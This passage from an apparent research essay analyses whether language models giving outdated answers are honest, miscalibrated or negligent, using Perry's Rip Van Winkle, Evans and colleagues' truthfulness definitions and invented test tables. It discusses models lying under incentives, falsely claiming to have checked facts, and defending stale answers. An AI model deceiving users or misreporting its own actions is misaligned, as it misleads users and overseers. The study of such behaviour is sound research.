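Perry distinguishes the state a believer is in from what the believer believes by being in that state. In one of his examples, Rip Van Winkle sleeps for twenty years and wakes in the same state, still thinking of himself as a young man, but most of the beliefs that state gives him are now false. The 2022 model resembles Rip if someone uses it in 2026 without telling it the date. Its parameters haven't changed, but what was a true belief about 2022 has become a false one about 2026. If the comparison holds, "B is the coach" matches what the model believes, and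 the model is honest but mistaken.

The philosopher David Kaplan used the same story to ask whether Rip keeps his old beliefs at all. In the version that Bozickovic discusses in *Belief Retention* (2014), Rip thinks "today is beautiful" on the day he falls asleep. He wakes believing he has slept for one night, and says "yesterday was beautiful". But "yesterday" refers to the day before he woke, which he slept through and may have been dull. The philosopher Gareth Evans (not the Evans of *Truthful AI*) held that Rip has lost his original belief. Kaplan found this strange, because Rip seems to remember the day. Bozickovic agrees with Kaplan that Rip has kept the belief. So does Perry in a later essay, *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, where he argues that beliefs are remarkably easy to retain.

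If Kaplan is right, Rip has a true belief about one day but says something false about another. Rip would then be dishonest under a literal reading of the rule that an honest speaker believes everything he says, even though he isn't trying to deceive anyone. A model that learned only that B was the coach in 2022 could likewise write "B is the coach" in 2026 without having any belief about 2026.

One way to find out is to ask the model, "Who coaches the team in 2026?" If it still names B, it probably has a false belief and stated it honestly. If it answers that B has left, its earlier statement contradicted its belief, which is dishonest by Evans and colleagues' definition and could be a lie by Ren and colleagues'. If it answers that its information ends in 2022, its earlier statement went beyond what it believed. Evans and colleagues' definition also rules this out, because an honest system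 asserts only what it believes, but it is not a lie by Ren and colleagues' definition, because there was no belief to contradict.

Unlike Rip Van Winkle, who fell asleep with one view of the date, a model learns from text written over many years. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply can differ widely. When they do, the model may have no single belief about what year it is.

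### Verdicts on five cases

The table shows how each definition applies to five cases. In four of them, the 2022 model states in 2026 that B coaches the team. In the case about fiction, the model's answer is true, but the model treated the facts as invented in its reasoning.

| Case | Evans and colleagues: honest? | Evans and colleagues: negligent falsehood? | Kadavath and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Chern and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
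|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No date in the prompt | Yes, if it believes B is still the coach | Probably, and largely the developer's | Fails truthfulness and calibration | Fails self-knowledge | Fails self-knowledge | No lie |
| Correct date in the prompt | Only if it believes the claim about 2026 | Yes | Fails truthfulness and calibration | Fails self-knowledge, perhaps self-expression | Fails self-knowledge | No lie if neutral answers also name B |
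| Readable internal signal of change | Yes, unless the signal is a belief | Yes, if the system could use the signal | Fails truthfulness and calibration | Fails self-expression if the signal is knowledge | Depends on whether the signal is available to the model | No lie if neutral answers also name B |
| Reasoning calls the present fictional, answer asserts it | No, if the reasoning shows its belief | No | Truthful, but poorly calibrated | Fails self-expression | Unclear | No lie if neutral answers match |
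| "As of today", without checking | Perhaps about the coach, but not about having checked | Yes | Fails truthfulness and calibration | Fails self-knowledge | Fails self-knowledge | No lie about the coach |

If a third of teams replace their coach each year, the chance that B is still the coach after four years is about 20 percent, so the unqualified statement is very likely to be false. With no date in the prompt, the model can't work out that four years have passed, but it could have said "as of 2022". The model gave no number for its confidence, so judging its calibration means assuming that readers take an unqualified statement as a sign of high confidence.

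The self-knowledge requirement can be very strict. In one benchmark that Li and colleagues review, a model is supposed to recognize that it can't answer requests for the latest information, such as the most-watched films on Netflix. By that standard, a model without web search would fail even if it correctly named C.

Li and colleagues include information in the prompt among the knowledge that a model should express. If the prompt gives the correct date, a model that can repeat it but answers as if it were 2022 arguably fails to do this, although the problem may be that it didn't draw the right conclusion from the date. A model that ignores the date also appears to meet the consistency requirement perfectly, because it gives the same answer with and without the date, even though the date is relevant and should affect the answer.

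A probe can often detect from a model's activations that a fact has probably changed. Evans and colleagues expect that a good method of attributing beliefs will identify states that correspond to the computations behind a system's behavior. Nobody has shown that models use the signal the probe detects, so it doesn't yet count as a belief by that standard. Chern and colleagues similarly require a model to act on its internal awareness only when the model can access that information.

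Li and colleagues also cite a much broader definition, under which an honest model can express in words everything its internal states represent. A model that can't report the drift signal would not meet this definition, but probably no current model would, since activations contain a great deal that models can't report.

Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who says something she believes but other staff know to be false. One might say that the company lied even though she didn't. Similarly, if one part of a model carries information that B has probably left and another part produces the answer, no single part may have stated something it disbelieved. Evans and colleagues give this as a reason to hold the whole system to a standard of truthfulness.

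Gemini 3 gave correct answers about 2026 after treating the news reports in its reasoning as possible satire or fiction. If that reasoning shows what the model believed, it was stating things it doubted, so its true answers are arguably more dishonest than most of the false answers in the other cases. The model also seems to have been miscalibrated in the opposite direction from those cases, with too little confidence in accurate reports.

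There are two reasons for doubt. Google shows only summaries of the reasoning, and a model that thinks it is in a hypothetical exercise may be answering within that exercise, as a student does when an exam question describes an imaginary company. But the user asked a real question and could not tell that the model had treated it as hypothetical. Ren and colleagues' method would probably miss this case, because it compares answers with other answers and doesn't examine the reasoning.

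The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Demonstratives and Indexicals* classifies "today" as a pure indexical, a word whose context of use automatically determines what it refers to. If a model writes "as of today" in 2026 without checking the date, the phrase therefore refers to the actual day in 2026, even if the model takes the year to be 2022.

Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators score an ambiguous statement by weighting each interpretation according to how likely a listener is to adopt it. Suppose nine in ten readers take "B coaches the team" as a claim about 2026, and one in ten takes it as a report of what the model learned in training. If evaluators give the first interpretation an accuracy of 0 and the second 1, the statement scores 0.1. Adding "as of today" rules out the second interpretation, so the score falls to 0.

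Many readers would also assume that the model had checked. If the model said it had, that would be a separate false claim, and the conversation record would show that it had made no search.

If B had stayed, "as of today, B coaches the team" would be true by luck, but it would still have been unacceptably likely to be false when the model wrote it. Evans and colleagues call such a statement a suspected falsehood and suggest that evaluators could withdraw a penalty if it later proves true.

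### Calibration, dishonesty or negligence?

Poor calibration explains most stale answers well. This explanation doesn't require a theory of machine belief, and it suggests a remedy: lowering the model's confidence to account for the chance that a fact has changed, as Zhang and Choi did.

But calibration is a property of many answers, and a model with 20 percent confidence in each name can be perfectly calibrated while naming the wrong coach four times in five. A calibrated model also may not convey its confidence to the user. Suppose the 2022 model gives a 20 percent probability when asked how likely it is that B is still the coach, but answers the next user, without qualification, that B coaches the team. The estimate is reasonable, but the second answer leaves it out.

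The case for calling a stale answer dishonest is strongest when the model has the date and its cutoff in the prompt. A person who knew her information was four years old and that coaches rarely last that long would mislead a listener by simply saying "B is the coach", and the model has the same information she does.

However, a model can have information without drawing the right conclusion from it. Perry's professor might have had a clock on his wall, and he still wouldn't have been pretending that the meeting was later. Models often seem to make this kind of mistake, since many of those that Phan and Nguyen tested ignored a date in the system prompt but used one in the question. A failure to apply the date explains this pattern better than dishonesty does, because a model that was concealing information it had would have no obvious reason to stop when the date moved to the question.

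Alternatively, the model may be right about the coach and wrong only about the year. This explanation seems correct for the 2022 model that names B when its prompt gives no date. It doesn't explain stale-recall errors or anachronisms, in which the name was already out of date at the cutoff. If the prompt gives the date and a model still answers as if it were 2022, the model has failed to use information it was given.

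Negligence avoids these difficulties because it depends on who could have prevented the falsehood, not on what the model believed. The developer can be as much at fault as the model. Evans and colleagues suggest that a developer or owner who should reasonably have given a system some information be held responsible as if they had deployed a system that "knowingly" made the false statement. The current date is about the easiest information for a developer to supply. An outside company that builds a product on a model and leaves out the date would share the blame.

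The same reasoning applies to old sources. When Copilot used a 2006 article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, the error wasn't in the article. Evans and colleagues excuse a system that had good reason to believe a misleading source. If it had no good reason, they blame the developer or whoever directed the system.

A negligence standard also closes a loophole through which a developer could pass an honesty test by keeping a model ignorant. Evans and colleagues warn that if training rewards both honesty and a particular falsehood, a system could satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. Withholding the date could have a similar effect, because a model that assumes it is 2022 can state outdated facts honestly.

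One objection is that negligence depends on what other AI systems can do. Evans and colleagues suggest comparing a statement with what similar systems say in the same situation. If all those systems name B, none would count as negligent. Evans and colleagues recognize this problem and propose that evaluators could build their own system for comparison. There is already evidence that models can do better on changing facts, since many of the models Phan and Nguyen tested did so once the question included the date.

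A strict standard could also lead developers to put a caveat on every answer. Evans and colleagues compare such caveats to the long terms of service that customers ignore, but expect users to prefer systems without needless ones. They would also set different thresholds for different subjects, so a claim about a medical guideline could require more care than one about who coaches a football team.

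An ordinary stale answer is therefore best described as negligent, and poor calibration is often the cause. But the standard ignores why a system made a statement, so it can't be used to tell whether a model was hiding something. Showing that a stale answer was dishonest requires separate evidence that the model believed something else.

### What inconsistency shows

A model that tells one user that A coaches the team and another that B does can't be right both times, but it isn't necessarily being dishonest. The two answers may refer to different years, in which case they don't show that the model's beliefs are contradictory. One can test this by asking the same question in two contexts, then specifying the same date in both and checking whether the answers still differ.

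Suppose one conversation with the 2022 model begins with a user's memories of the team's 2019 season, and another begins with a question about ticket prices. In both, the user then asks who coaches the team. A researcher repeats each conversation twenty times, then does the same with a question about March 2022. The results, invented for illustration, might look like this.

| Question | Named A after talk of 2019 | Named A after talk of tickets | Difference |
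|---|---|---|---|
| Who coaches the team? | 14 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 55 points |
| Who coached the team in March 2022? | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 5 points |

With so few answers, chance could easily produce a difference of five points, but not one of 55. The mention of 2019 apparently changed which year the model answered for, but not who it named as the coach in 2022. As a further check, a question about March 2019 should produce A in both contexts.

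The test should use a date within the period the training data covers, because the model could only guess about 2026. The date should be in the question, since models often fail to apply a date in the system prompt. The researcher also needs a control question with a neutral addition, such as "according to the club's records", because any change in wording can affect the answers. If the neutral phrase removes the difference too, the date may not have been the cause.

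The test also clarifies when inconsistency should count against a model. Chern and colleagues require answers to stay the same when only irrelevant conditions change. A mention of 2019 could reasonably affect how a model interprets a question about "the coach", but it is irrelevant to a question about who coached the team in March 2022.

### Why a remaining difference is not proof of deceit

Suppose that with the date fixed in the question, the model still names A in 12 of 20 conversations about the 2019 season but in only 2 of 20 about tickets. This difference could arise without dishonesty. The model may have learned both names without clearly learning when each was correct, or the earlier mention of 2019 may have made A more probable despite the later date. Experiments have found both problems in models with no apparent reason to deceive anyone.

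Showing deceit requires evidence that the answer follows an incentive. In a more precise version of their definition, Evans and colleagues describe a lie as a falsehood from a speaker whose statements closely track what benefits the speaker, and hardly track the facts, across many similar situations. A researcher could therefore keep the date fixed and change only the incentive, for example by asking the model to write a press statement for a club that would avoid a fine if A had been in charge in March 2022. If the model names B every time someone asks neutrally but names A in the press statement, it has contradicted a stable belief in a situation that rewards doing so. The evidence is stronger if the model names B again when the club would avoid the fine only if B had been in charge.

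Ren and colleagues' method has much the same structure, and they avoid most of the difficulty with dates by choosing years within a model's training data where possible. The method is still imperfect for individual cases. On a sample of 150 examples, its automated verdicts agreed with verdicts based on human labels 86.4 percent of the time.

Ren and colleagues' treatment of inconsistent beliefs also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models each contradict 40 percent of their stable beliefs under pressure. One has stable beliefs about all 100 facts in a test and tells 40 lies, so its honesty score is 60 percent. The other has stable beliefs about only 50 of the facts and tells 20 lies, so its score is 80 percent. The second model appears more honest only because it has fewer stable beliefs. Ren and colleagues also calculate lying rates that exclude facts on which a model has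 no stable belief, which would give both models a rate of 40 percent. That rate is safer to use for facts that change, because models often have competing versions of them.

### Why consistency is not proof of honesty

A model that gives the same outdated answer every time may have learned that answer well, or it may be telling every user the same lie. If training has led a model to believe a falsehood, its answers will be consistent and will pass any test that compares them with its beliefs.

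Some consistency tests could reward a model for defending a stale answer. Chern and colleagues ask models whether their own earlier answers are reasonable, and count agreement as consistency. In another test, a user doubts the model's answer and suggests a wrong one, and the model scores well if it keeps its original answer. This makes sense for the fixed facts they used, but if a fact has changed, the user may be right. ChatGPT's insistence that US forces had not captured Maduro would count as consistency on such a test.

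Evans and colleagues propose asking a system follow-up questions about its earlier statements, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would judge them misleading, and checking that it never lies to cover up a mistake. After the 2022 model names B, a user could ask how recent its information is. If it replies that its information is from 2022 and that B may have left, it has corrected the false impression. If it instead says it checked this morning, although it made no search, it has made a new false claim that confusion about the year can't explain.
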